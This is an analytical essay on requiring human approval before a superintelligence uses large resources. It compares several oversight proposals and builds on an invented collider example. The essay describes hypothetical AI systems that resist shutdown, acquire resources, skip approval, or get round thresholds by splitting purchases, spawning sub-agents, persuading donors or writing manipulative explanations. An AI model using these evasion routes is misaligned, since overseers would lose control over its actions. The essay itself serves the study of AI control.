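# Requiring human approval before a superintelligence uses large resources

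## What an approval requirement is and why it targets resources

An approval requirement is a rule that forbids an AI system from taking a certain kind of action until a human has agreed to it. One proposal for controlling a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, is to require approval for every large use of resources. Suppose physicists ask a superintelligence to settle an open question about the fundamental forces. The system finds the existing data insufficient and concludes that it needs a particle collider far larger than any in existence. It may well be able to design the machine, buy the land, hire the contractors and start digging. Under the rule, it must first get a human's approval.

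Several authors have proposed related rules, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with his "preview", and the AI researcher John Schulman, with his "leash". The collider is an invented case, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described something close to it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he considers asking the first artificial general intelligence for the unified theory of physics. He doubts that it could answer, and imagines it replying, "I need you to build this machine and make these five measurements". People do the building in Altman's version, so they can refuse. Earlier in the interview, however, he calls it depressing to think that such a system could act in the physical world only by getting humans to do things, and he hopes for robots. Once a system has robots, or money to pay contractors, people lose the veto that their labour gave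 them, and an approval requirement would restore it.

### The size of the request

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the 27-kilometre Large Hadron Collider and hopes to follow it with the Future Circular Collider, a 90.7-kilometre ring at an average depth of 200 metres. The first stage, which would collide electrons with positrons, would cost an estimated 15 billion Swiss francs over about 12 years from the early 2030s. Builders would have to dig out some 16 million tonnes of material, and the machine could need as much electricity as a city of 700,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos*. CERN's *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized* has the first machine starting in the mid-2040s and a second, for protons, in the 2070s. The project has not yet been approved. CERN (2026) expects its Council to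 decide by 2028, and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in October that difficult funding talks still lay ahead.

A superintelligence with the same curiosity might want much more than humans contemplate. Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, worked out what it would take to reach the Planck energy, about $1.2 \times 10^{28}$ electronvolts, which is the most natural scale at which to look for a theory that unites gravity with the other forces. CERN's proposed proton machine would reach about $10^{14}$ electronvolts, roughly a hundred trillion times less. The minimum size of an accelerator grows with the energy of the particle and shrinks as the electric or magnetic fields get stronger. Even at the field strength where an electric field starts to create electrons and positrons from empty space, the accelerator would be more than ten times the radius of the Sun. Atoms deform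 in much weaker fields, so a machine of ordinary matter would be several thousand times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Because the collisions of interest are so rare, running it would take about as much energy as converting the whole mass of a hundred Suns would release.

Lacki writes about extraterrestrial civilisations, whose colliders astronomers might be able to detect. He proposes curiosity as their motive, with no greed or hostility involved, so the case is useful for thinking about AI systems with innocent goals.

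### The parts of the rule

The AI safety wiki on GreaterWrong gives Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence, an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every area. Bostrom counts social skills among those areas, along with wisdom and creativity in science. Social skills matter for any rule that depends on human consent. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) quotes a 1966 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. A superintelligence might therefore seek resources for its own improvement as well as for its instruments.

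An approval requirement has four parts. The *trigger* is the condition that makes an action subject to approval, such as a cost above a set sum. The *request* is the system's description of the planned action, with its reasons, costs and expected effects. The *approver* is the person or body that grants or refuses the request. *Enforcement* is whatever makes the system wait for the answer. A rule is self-enforced if the system follows it because its developers trained or designed it to. It is externally enforced if something outside the system's control blocks unapproved actions, as when a bank releases no payment without a human signature.

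Engineers say this arrangement has a human in the loop, because nothing happens until a human decides. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and may intervene. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a related distinction between control, which operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which comes afterwards or works at the level of policy and governance. An approval requirement is a form of control. They add that control depends either on limits set in advance or on human judgment at the moment of action. An approval requirement uses both, since a preset limit (the trigger) determines when a human has to judge. They also warn that some systems include a human only as a formality, with no real room for that person's judgment.

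People easily confuse an approval requirement with a ban, a fixed budget, monitoring or an off switch. A ban on giant colliders would rule out the machine whatever its merits. A fixed budget lets the system spend freely up to a ceiling and nothing beyond it. An approval requirement can have the same ceiling, but a human decides whether a plan that exceeds it goes ahead. Under monitoring, the system starts digging and a human may notice and object. An off switch lets a human stop a system that is already at work, usually by stopping everything else it was doing too. An approval requirement differs most clearly from monitoring and the off switch when the humans do nothing because they are asleep, busy or undecided. The system then builds the collider if only a monitor or an off switch is in place, whereas an approval requirement that holds prevents it from starting.

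### Why a harmless goal leads to resources

An approval requirement could apply to any action, such as publishing a text or contacting a stranger. The case for applying it to resource use rests largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable systems with very different final goals would have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument using a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Omohundro (2008) argues that, unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It has a reason to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarks that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends.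 The robot also needs computing power to choose its moves, and it would play better with chess books and tutors, which cost money. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own site, explains that the robot therefore forms the subgoal of getting more computing power and money. The same reasoning applies to other goals, so a robot built to measure the mass of the Higgs boson would seek magnets and tunnels instead of books and tutors. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" in an economic sense, meaning that a system can act against them but will then serve its goal less well.

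In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalizes this point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because they have instrumental reasons to do so. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't rely on a system's intelligence to keep it from using up a planet to calculate one more decimal place.

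How many resources would a modest goal take? Precision is a good test, since CERN's director-general himself describes the purpose of the new ring as "ultra-precise measurements" of the Higgs boson and other particles. Take $N$ independent measurements of a constant, each with a typical random error $s$. The error of their average is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Making the average ten times more precise, which adds one decimal place, takes a hundred times as many measurements. Adding six decimal places takes a trillion times as many. Repetition doesn't remove an instrument's systematic errors, so at some point a better instrument has to replace it. Each extra measurement adds less precision than the last, but the gain never reaches zero, so a system whose only goal is to measure something more precisely always has a reason to continue.

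Gans, an economist, shows why it matters whether the value of extra resources ever falls to zero. In his model, an AI system gets value $\pi(x)$ from an amount $x$ of resources, and the world contains $X$ in total. The system ends up with everything if it is stronger than every human and would still gain value from more resources when it already has them all, so that $\pi'(X) > 0$. If extra resources stop adding value at some amount below $X$, something remains for everyone else. With today's technology, a paperclip factory would reach that point, because paperclips require certain metals and the factory has no use for other resources. A system that can do research may find ways to use them.

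A finite goal, such as reaching ten decimal places and then stopping, may not fix this. Gans recounts Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book, about an AI system told to make a million paperclips. The system can never be certain that it has made a million, because it might have miscounted. If making extra paperclips doesn't harm the goal, it makes more to be safe. If the order was for *exactly* a million, it spends its resources recounting them with ever better equipment. Similarly, a system that has its ten decimal places would build a second collider to check the first. This happens only if the system gives too little weight, or none, to the resources it consumes and still cares about removing the last bit of doubt. A designer can create both conditions by specifying the obvious goal and nothing else.

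Gallow questions the general thesis in *Instrumental Convergence?*, using decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires. He concludes that we should not think the agent more likely than not to choose in ways that promote its own survival or the acquisition of resources. One reply is that convergence concerns actions that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals *later*, and that a model of a single choice leaves those out. The dispute matters a lot for predictions about systems with unknown goals. It matters less for the collider, because people chose that goal and it requires equipment.

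Gans himself finds a different kind of exception, which applies if an AI system can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AI systems. It then has reason not to switch on one that specialises in gaining power, because it could not control that system, just as humans could not control the original one. The result depends on that assumption. It also concerns taking resources from others, so it does not cover a system that already has a large bank account and can start a tunnel without taking anything from anyone.

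If convergence holds even roughly, resources are a convenient place for a check. Overseers may be unable to reliably determine a system's ultimate goals, but they can count money, land, electricity and compute (the processing power, chips and data centres that AI systems run on). Because many goals would lead to the same purchases, a single rule about purchases would apply even to systems whose goals nobody foresaw.

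### The argument in five premises

The proposal amounts to an argument that an approval requirement would keep a superintelligence's use of resources safe. Its premises are:

1. Every dangerous use of resources sets off the trigger.
2. The system waits for the answer, because it wants to or because something stops it from going ahead.
3. The approvers attend to the request.
4. The approvers can judge the request.
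5. The right people hold the power to approve, and the rule lasts.

If all five are true, no dangerous use of resources goes ahead without the informed agreement of the people entitled to give it. This conclusion is only about consent, so those people could understand the collider perfectly and still approve it when building it would be foolish. The conclusion also doesn't cover harm that a system could do with hardly any resources.

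Each premise rules out a different way for the collider to get built. Without the first, the system might assemble it from ten thousand purchases, each too small to count. Without the second, the system submits the request and starts digging whether or not it is approved. The third fails if the approver gets hundreds of requests a week and signs some without reading them. The fourth fails if the approver reads every page but can't tell whether the machine is safe. The fifth fails if the approver is a company that profits from approving, or a government that drops the rule once a rival country stops requiring approval.

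The argument needs all five premises, so modest doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give the whole set about 59 per cent ($0.9^5$). The probabilities need to be conditional because the premises may well fail together. A system with a reason not to wait for permission has the same reason to split its purchases and to leave out of its requests whatever would make a human refuse.

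## Proposals that a powerful system ask before acting

The five premises combine ideas from proposals that address different dangers. Bostrom was concerned about commands that the person giving them would regret, and John Schulman about companies that run faster than any human can follow. The developers of today's AI agents worry about an assistant that spends someone's money on the wrong thing. The proposals therefore differ in when the system must ask, what it must ask, who approves the request, and how the requirement is enforced.

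### Genies and their orders

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorts advanced AI systems by how they take orders. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. A genie could offer a preview, in which it predicts the main consequences of a command, describes them to the user and asks for confirmation before going ahead. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, adds that Bostrom thinks a sovereign could offer a preview too, and that he considers the difference between genies and sovereigns small.

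In this proposal, every command triggers a preview that people can approve or reject. Suppose physicists tell a genie, an AI that carries out commands, to settle their question about the fundamental forces. The genie replies that it would build a ring-shaped particle collider and gives the length, cost and construction time. The physicists can then say no and order something cheaper. Nobody has to set a threshold in advance, because every command produces a preview. But one command can involve thousands of decisions, and the preview covers all of them at once, before anyone has examined the rock at the site. If the plan changes later, nobody has confirmed the new one.

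Grace raises the deeper problem of a genie that tries hard to do what its users want but has a slightly wrong idea of what they value. The future is large and complicated, so the genie has to summarize it and choose which details to mention. It already understands the obvious things people care about, so whatever would ruin the outcome is probably subtle. The genie will point out a subtle detail only if it suspects that someone might mind. A preview therefore helps mainly when the genie knows it is unsure what people value. If the collider's cooling system would drain a lake, and the genie is wrongly certain that nobody cares about the lake, the preview won't mention it.

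This objection is weaker against a rule about resources than against previews in general. A standard form could require figures for money, land, electricity and water, regardless of what the genie believes about human values. The lake would then appear on the form as a quantity of water, and a careful approver might ask where the water comes from.

Grace also considers how much the arrangement would slow a system down, since somebody has to be present to consent. The delay is small if a person checks in once a day and the system does an enormous amount of work in between, but severe if a person has to understand every decision about how the system allocates its own internal resources. Even a delay that matters little compared with avoiding a catastrophe could leave supervised systems unable to compete with more autonomous ones. Grace thinks this especially likely where the supervision mostly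 guards against terrible but improbable outcomes. The owner of such a system would bear the delay every day and might never see the benefit.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky favours studying a more limited kind of genie. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines it as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. The system must be able to complete each order with bounded effort and resources, and must not rate the result ever higher the more effort it puts in. If designers could build that in, the system would stop once it reached an acceptable answer, so it would have no motive for a second collider to check the first.

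A task-directed system can also ask its user questions before and during the work, which compensates for the preview settling everything at the start. According to Arbital, however, this requires that an ambiguous situation arise and that the system recognise it as ambiguous. Asking therefore depends on the system's own uncertainty, so a system that is confident the physicists would want a collider would not ask about it, however large it was.

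In the discussion under the article, Yudkowsky describes a version with a better trigger for asking. The system tries not to affect things needlessly, and it tells its users about any large effects it expects so that they can check them. It describes its plan and the probable consequences, then carries out the plan after people have checked it. They look at the results before making their next request. The system would report the collider because the collider is big, whether or not it expected anyone to object. It would sometimes avoid harmless effects and ask needless questions, but Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks "large effect" is probably much easier to specify than "harm", which requires a good grasp of human values. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts in the same exchange that the problem is easier.

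Even supporters of the task-directed system don't present it as safe. According to Arbital, choosing it over a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Open problems include deciding what to ask the user about and asking without manipulating them. The people who give the orders also face temptation for as long as they use the system, whereas the builders of a sovereign face it mainly during development.

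### Limiting the system or dividing the work

Omohundro, who gave the example of a chess robot that resists being turned off, proposes to address that danger with a staged plan he calls the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. The first powerful systems would run only on specified hardware and use only specified resources, and their builders would have mathematical proofs that the systems stay within those limits. People would then use these systems to help develop more capable and less constrained ones.

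Within each stage, the system has a fixed budget and no one to ask for more, so an early system could not get a collider. Between stages, people decide whether the next generation may have a larger budget. They make far fewer decisions than they would with a preview, but each one matters more because it covers everything the new systems might do with the larger budget. The plan also depends on proofs about how software and hardware behave in the physical world. It is possible to prove that a program never exceeds its memory allocation, but much harder to prove that a system that talks to people never persuades one of them to spend money on its behalf.

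Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, would divide the work among many systems. In his open-agency model, some AI systems draft competing plans and others criticise them. Humans choose a plan and fund it, and further systems carry it out as a set of bounded tasks. The physicists would receive several collider designs, and perhaps a proposal to reanalyse the old data for a thousandth of the price. Each would come with criticism from systems that did not draft it.

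Drexler's approver can compare alternatives, whereas an approver who sees one plan can only accept or reject it, and may not know that a cheaper one exists. Enforcement also depends less on good behaviour, since the system that drafts a plan doesn't control the money to carry it out. Much depends on whether the critics are independent. If the drafters and critics are copies of one model, they may share blind spots or a reason not to report a flaw.

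### Schulman's leash

John Schulman's proposal comes closest to the rule about the collider. He presented it in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), while he was at OpenAI, which he had co-founded, and called it a preliminary idea on which he wanted feedback. FAR.AI, the research organisation that published the transcript, dates the talk 9 December 2023. Its event page lists the same date for most of the talks, but lists the workshop itself as 10 and 11 December (*New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, 2023).

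Schulman starts by assuming that researchers have kept the hardest problem, alignment, under control, and that the most powerful systems basically do what people intend. In his scenario, AI then becomes better than humans at practically every job, which creates a strong economic incentive to let it make the decisions as well. Companies run by AI would move much faster than those run by people, because AI systems think faster and don't need the same motivation or pay. The same could happen to armies and governments. Other people have suggested slowing or pausing development, or avoiding kinds of training that may be dangerous, such as reinforcement learning over long horizons, in which a system learns by trial and error on long tasks. Schulman thinks all these ideas are flawed, and offers his own, which he calls "deeply flawed in its own ways".

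He proposes that a sufficiently capable system should ask for human approval before any consequential action. He calls this a leash, but says the word is slightly wrong because the model itself enforces the limit. Developers would have to define "consequential". His examples are a large enough transaction and an action that significantly affects a person, such as firing someone.

Schulman wants the human approver to understand the rationale for an action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "Okay". The AI might first have to teach the person a good deal of background, and it might even quiz them on it. For example, an official asked to release 15 billion Swiss francs for a collider would first learn why the existing data can't settle the question, what the machine might find and what else the money could buy. If he failed the quiz because he had only skimmed the summary, construction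 would not start.

The quiz is the most original part of the proposal, because it tests the approver's understanding, which most other proposals take for granted. Its weakness is that the system requesting approval also writes the lesson and marks the answers. Arbital lists a closely related problem for task-directed systems, that of explaining things to people without choosing the explanation purely by how well it scores. A system that searches thousands of possible lessons for the one most likely to produce a pass and an approval may find one that persuades better than it teaches. Even an honest pass shows only that the official understood what was in the lesson, which could cover the physics and leave out the lake. Having someone else set the questions would help with both problems.

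Schulman thinks work on the leash could start immediately and would be challenging but doable with the alignment techniques available when he wrote. The leash would also be useful before any superintelligence exists. An assistant about to spend its user's money, or give the user's credentials to an unfamiliar website, should ask first, if only to protect against phishing.

He concedes two main flaws. There would be a lot of pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. The most serious flaw, in his view, is that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they should be able to do. His example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because, as he tells it, their union lobbied for them. Every occupation could try the same thing, and society would lose many of the benefits of AI.

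Market pressure would expand what the system may do without approval and political pressure would reduce it, and in both cases the argument would be over which actions count as consequential. A rule that covers only very large uses of resources looks less vulnerable to political pressure than Schulman's broad rule. Requiring a human signature on a 15-billion-franc project protects hardly anyone's job, whereas requiring one on every dismissal could keep a whole personnel department employed.

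Schulman assumed that the systems basically do what people intend, so he doesn't list the possibility that the model stops enforcing its own leash. He designed the leash to keep humans in charge of an economy full of obedient machines. Using it on a superintelligence that may have the wrong goals requires a separate argument that such a system would keep asking for approval.

### Rules for agents already at work

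Developers have since written rules of this kind for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing software with little supervision. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, Shavit (2024) presented a paper he and colleagues wrote at OpenAI. In his example, a user asks an assistant to order a California roll from a local Japanese restaurant, and it instead buys a non-refundable $2,000 plane ticket from California to Japan. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the deployer (the company that runs it in a product) could have asked the user to confirm the payment, and the user could have withheld their credit card. Because any of the three could have prevented the mistake, perhaps none of them will feel responsible for it.

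Shavit and his colleagues therefore suggest practices for each party. For high-risk actions, they suggest that the deployer should either require the user's approval or block the action entirely. The check is in the deployer's software, so it doesn't depend on the model to ask. Approval also has a legal use, because if everyone knows in advance who is supposed to do what, courts and insurers can work out afterwards who failed to do it.

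Shavit notes that an agent could get around this arrangement if a deployer withheld its purchasing tool but let it send email, because it could email someone else and have them make the purchase. He also warns that people who face too many requests start to rubber-stamp them. He doesn't claim that the practices, even combined, would be enough to prevent catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

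OpenAI's most detailed rules on the subject are in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rules for agents date from 12 September 2025, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* three times since, most recently on 18 August 2026. Its notes on those revisions mention small unspecified edits but no change to the rules on autonomy.

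OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 allows an agent to act only within a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy". The scope covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the money, time and access it may use, and the points at which it must pause for clarification or approval. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the model lists the bookings it intends to make, with a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether to go ahead. Once the user approves the budget, the model can spend within it without asking about each purchase.

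Anything beyond the scope needs new approval from the original user or developer, even if the model predicts that the action would be in the user's best interest. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. An agent that delegates part of the job must hold its sub-agents to the same limits. Certain high-risk activities, including hacking, self-modification and "resource acquisition", are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions".

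Another rule in the same document bars the model from adopting aims of its own, such as "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources", but lets it consider such things insofar as they are strictly instrumental to following its instructions. Instrumental convergence concerns this case, in which a system seeks resources as a means to another goal. The rule against independent aims would not stop the collider, since a system could sincerely regard the machine as a means of answering the physicists' question. The rule about scope does cover the collider, because it requires explicit authorization for acquiring resources, whatever the purpose.

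That rule is in some tension with the help OpenAI expects from an agent. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that when instructions are incomplete, it expects the model to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling the effects on the real world. "Settle this question about the fundamental forces" is an incomplete instruction. Choosing which papers to read is clearly a detail and buying land for a tunnel clearly isn't, but many steps fall in between, such as renting a laboratory for a month.

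In this scheme, the people who gave the order are also the ones who approve its scope. OpenAI gives the rule on scope its highest level of authority, so users cannot switch it off, but they still decide how large the scope is. If the physicists had the money and wanted the collider, they could authorize it themselves. Unless the project broke one of the Spec's other prohibitions, the Spec would not require them to consult the people who live above the tunnel.

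OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. It wants each scope to have a structured record listing the permitted tools, deadline and maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce these limits. A payment system that reads the maximum cost from this record could refuse an excessive purchase even if the model failed to apply the limit or deliberately broke it.

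Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to relying on rules. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes clear rules as most useful where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. A purchase on the scale of a collider would seem to meet that test. When Claude's priorities conflict, the constitution generally puts being "broadly safe" first, ahead of ethics. Being broadly safe means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI during the current period of development. The reason for this order is that training is imperfect, and a model might have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. The constitution therefore asks Claude to respect such oversight even when confident in its own reasoning.

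Anthropic illustrates this minimal form of oversight with authorized people who tell Claude to stop an action. If the physicists refuse the collider, Claude should not build it, however good its arguments are. But this duty applies only when someone tells Claude to stop. For Claude to wait for an answer before acting, it would also need to judge that this is a case where it should ask first.

The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A system that designs and builds scientific instruments might well be one of them. In its January 2026 announcement, *Claude new constitution*, Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always match the document.

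OpenAI's Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company intends to train its own models. They are not laws, and each company can rewrite its own document. Developers can, however, bind their customers through the terms on which they supply a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic's revised usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, requires qualified human oversight of decisions that affect people's health, finances, legal rights, livelihoods or access to essential services. This would cover Schulman's example of firing someone. Operators must also be able to monitor and stop autonomous physical equipment that could be dangerous, and the equipment must remain safe if Claude disconnects. A tunnel-boring machine under Claude's control would therefore need an off switch and someone to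 watch it, which is a weaker requirement than human approval before the machine starts.

The best-known attempt at a rule for all developers came from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on a statement about red lines for AI. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another is a ban on actions that unduly increase a system's power and influence, though its reach depends on how "unduly" is interpreted. Building a collider would probably cross neither line, but gathering the money and land for it might cross the second. The statement is not binding, and its signatories were asking governments and developers to adopt the red lines.

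None of these proposals sets a general amount above which a system must ask for approval. The only budget is the $4,000 for the trip to London, and it applies to one user and one task. The proposals differ most in how they are enforced, from training the model to having someone else control the money.

| Proposal | Trigger | Request | Approver | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's preview | Every command | A prediction of the main consequences | The user who gave the command | The system's own design |
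| Task-directed AGI, as on Arbital | Ambiguity that the system notices; in Yudkowsky's version, large expected effects | A question, or a plan with its probable consequences | The user | The system's own design, with bounded tasks |
| Omohundro's staged plan | The move to a less constrained generation of systems | None within a stage | The people who develop the next stage | Proven limits on hardware and resources |
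| Drexler's open agency | Every plan that needs funds | Competing plans with criticism of each | The people who choose and pay | Separation of planning from funding |
| Schulman's leash | A consequential action, such as a large transaction or a dismissal | Reasons, costs and benefits, with teaching and perhaps a quiz | A human who understands the case | The model itself |
| Shavit's practice for agents | A high-risk action | A prompt to confirm | The user | The deployer's software |
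| Beijing red lines | Self-copying or self-improvement | Not specified | A human, not further specified | None until governments or developers adopt them |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Any step outside the agreed scope, including unauthorized resource acquisition | A proposed scope, with budget and deadline | The original user or developer | Training, plus records that the platform can check |
| Anthropic's constitution | Left largely to Claude's judgment | Left largely to Claude's judgment | Appropriately authorized humans | Training |

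## Which uses of resources should need permission

The first premise of the argument is that every dangerous use of resources sets off the trigger. A simple escalation rule from AI agent design partly satisfies this premise by requiring the agent to ask a human if its confidence is low, the act is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. The collider would meet at least the last two conditions, since nobody can easily undo a 90-kilometre tunnel and 15 billion Swiss francs exceeds any sensible limit.

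Of these conditions, cost is the easiest to enforce from outside, because spending is recorded in invoices and a bank can refuse every payment above a limit without knowing what the payment is for. Confidence and irreversibility are harder for an outsider to check, since only the agent can report how confident it is, and whether an act is irreversible is partly a matter of opinion.

In 2026, scientists, AI developers and government safety institutes agreed in Singapore that people can't approve each step in a long chain of actions and should instead make decisions at defined points. Those points should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. People might approve a dangerous step beforehand, watch a moderately risky one as it happens, and review harmless ones in batches. As an agent proves reliable, they can relax these requirements.

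Risk is a better basis for requiring approval than cost. A hospital wing may cost 50 million francs and endanger nobody, while a few thousand francs' worth of custom DNA could be the first step towards a pandemic. But someone has to estimate the risk to know whether approval is needed, and often that will be the system itself. Relaxing the requirement is also hard to justify for a superintelligence, because a hundred sensible hotel bookings are weak evidence of what it would do with 15 billion francs. The Singapore group's advice on agents covers malfunctions, misuse and takeover by attackers. It explicitly leaves out an agent that works exactly as built and effectively pursues the wrong goal, which is the main worry about a superintelligence.

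### What to count

A permission threshold set in money is very useful because one number covers magnets, land and labour. But a price reflects what people will pay, so dangerous things can be cheap. A system can also gain resources without buying them. Its robots might mine ore and build more robots, with very little spending after the first few, or it might guess the password to a data centre and use it for free. The threshold should therefore count the market value of whatever the system gains control of, as well as what it spends.

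Energy is harder to do without. Digging the tunnel takes a lot of energy whether the system hires contractors or builds its own machines, and the finished collider needs a lot of electricity. An approval threshold set in megawatts would cover even a system that made everything for itself, if somebody metered its generators. The threshold wouldn't distinguish a collider from an aluminium smelter, so the approver would have to check what the power was for.

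Compute is the resource a system would most need to improve itself or run more copies of itself. There is a legal precedent for counting it in the EU's AI Act of 2024, under which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. But better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes more permissive over time. A superintelligence would probably be very good at finding such algorithms.

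Land and materials are easy to see, and construction usually needs planning permission anyway. But each material needs its own limit. The collider's builders could move thousands of tonnes of rock without endangering anyone, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency considers that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. People have to draw up the list of materials, and it will cover only the hazards they have thought of.

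A trigger could also depend on an action's effects, such as how hard they are to reverse. One rough measure of this is the cost of undoing them. Cancelling a hotel room costs a fee, refilling the tunnel would cost billions, and no amount of money would bring back an extinct species. Large projects tend to become irreversible gradually. The test boreholes and the first few metres of tunnel are easy to fill in, and there may be no single day on which the project becomes irreversible.

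The last candidate is the effect on other people's options. Suppose the collider's magnets need so much liquid helium that hospitals can't cool their scanners. The helium might be a small part of the budget and the supply might recover within a few years, but patients would miss their scans in the meantime. A trigger based on other people's options would cover this case, which the other triggers could easily miss. To apply it, somebody has to work out what the hospitals planned to do and how much helium they needed, and do the same for everyone else the project might affect.

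### Splitting a large purchase into small ones

Suppose the system must get permission for any purchase above 10 million francs. It could still buy the 15-billion-franc collider without permission by placing 15,000 orders of 1 million francs each.

Bank reporting rules have a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer with $50,000 could try to avoid the report by making six deposits of a little over $8,000. Federal law therefore makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the customer earned the money honestly. Banks must also add up the cash deposits they know one person has made in a business day and report the total if it is more than $10,000.

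Neither measure would be enough for the collider. The crime depends on the customer's purpose, but a system might avoid the trigger unintentionally, placing 15,000 orders because no supplier sells whole colliders. Daily totals would also stay too low, since 15,000 orders over a 12-year construction period come to about 3.4 a day, or 3.4 million francs, well below 10 million. An annual total would reach 1.25 billion francs and set off the trigger, but so would the ordinary spending of a system that runs a chain of supermarkets.

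Spending has to be added up by purpose. The collider's running total then reaches 10 million francs with the tenth order, so the system needs permission for the eleventh, at which point it has spent less than 0.1 per cent of the full price. The request should describe the whole project and its expected total cost, because if the approver considers only one million-franc order of magnets at a time, nobody decides whether to build the collider.

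This method depends on knowing what each order is for. A superconducting magnet can go into a collider or a hospital scanner, and the system itself states the purpose on the order form. Someone has to check the stated purposes against deliveries and building sites, which becomes much harder if the system is hiding something. Even an honest system will make purchases that serve several projects, such as a power station that supplies both the collider and a town. A cautious convention would count a shared purchase in full towards every project it serves.

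A system can also split a project among sub-agents. OpenAI's rule that sub-agents keep to their parent's limits would not prevent this if it meant that each one could spend a million francs without asking, since 15,000 sub-agents could then buy the collider with one order each. The first system doesn't have to create them all. If it creates ten agents, each of which creates ten more, there are 11,111 agents after four rounds, with 11 billion francs between them. Whatever a sub-agent spends must therefore come out of its parent's allowance, so that creating more agents leaves the total unchanged. The Singapore group makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping oversight coherent. That works within one company, but if the sub-agents belong to fifty companies, there may be nobody who sees the total.

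The hardest case is a system that gets other people to spend their money. Shavit gives the example of an agent that emails someone else to make a purchase, and the same method could work on a larger scale. If the system persuades 15 million people to give 1,000 francs each to a fund for fundamental physics, it has raised enough to build the collider while spending almost nothing itself. Each donor consents to their own gift, but none of them is responsible for judging the whole project, and some may not know that the money is for a collider.

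Counting all the money that an AI system influences would go too far. A shopping assistant that helps a million households each choose a 1,000-franc refrigerator influences a billion francs of spending but has no project of its own. A narrower rule would count only what other people spend on a plan that the system proposed or organised. This would cover the physics fund but not the refrigerators. It would still miss a trusted adviser that steers a research ministry towards colliders over many years through answers that are each reasonable.

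### Catastrophes that cost almost nothing

Some of the worst things a superintelligence could do cost almost nothing, so even perfect accounting would miss them. It could publish the design of a dangerous virus, or send a forged message that convinces a general that his country is under attack. Other people would then supply the laboratory or the missiles. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can cause severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy, so the system need not buy anything or even act on its own. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because at zero francs every message the system sent would need approval, including its requests for approval.

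I. J. Good's worry about machines that design better machines raises a related difficulty: a system can become more powerful without acquiring anything if it finds a much more efficient way to use the chips it already has.

One reply is that a disaster is different from a lasting loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the start of a failure, its spread, the breakdown of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover each need a separate explanation. To stay in power after a disaster, a system would have to keep its chips running, replace the ones that fail, generate electricity and deal with people who object. All of this takes resources on a scale that an approval trigger could cover. An approval requirement that failed to prevent a disaster might therefore still make it harder for the system to rule permanently afterward.

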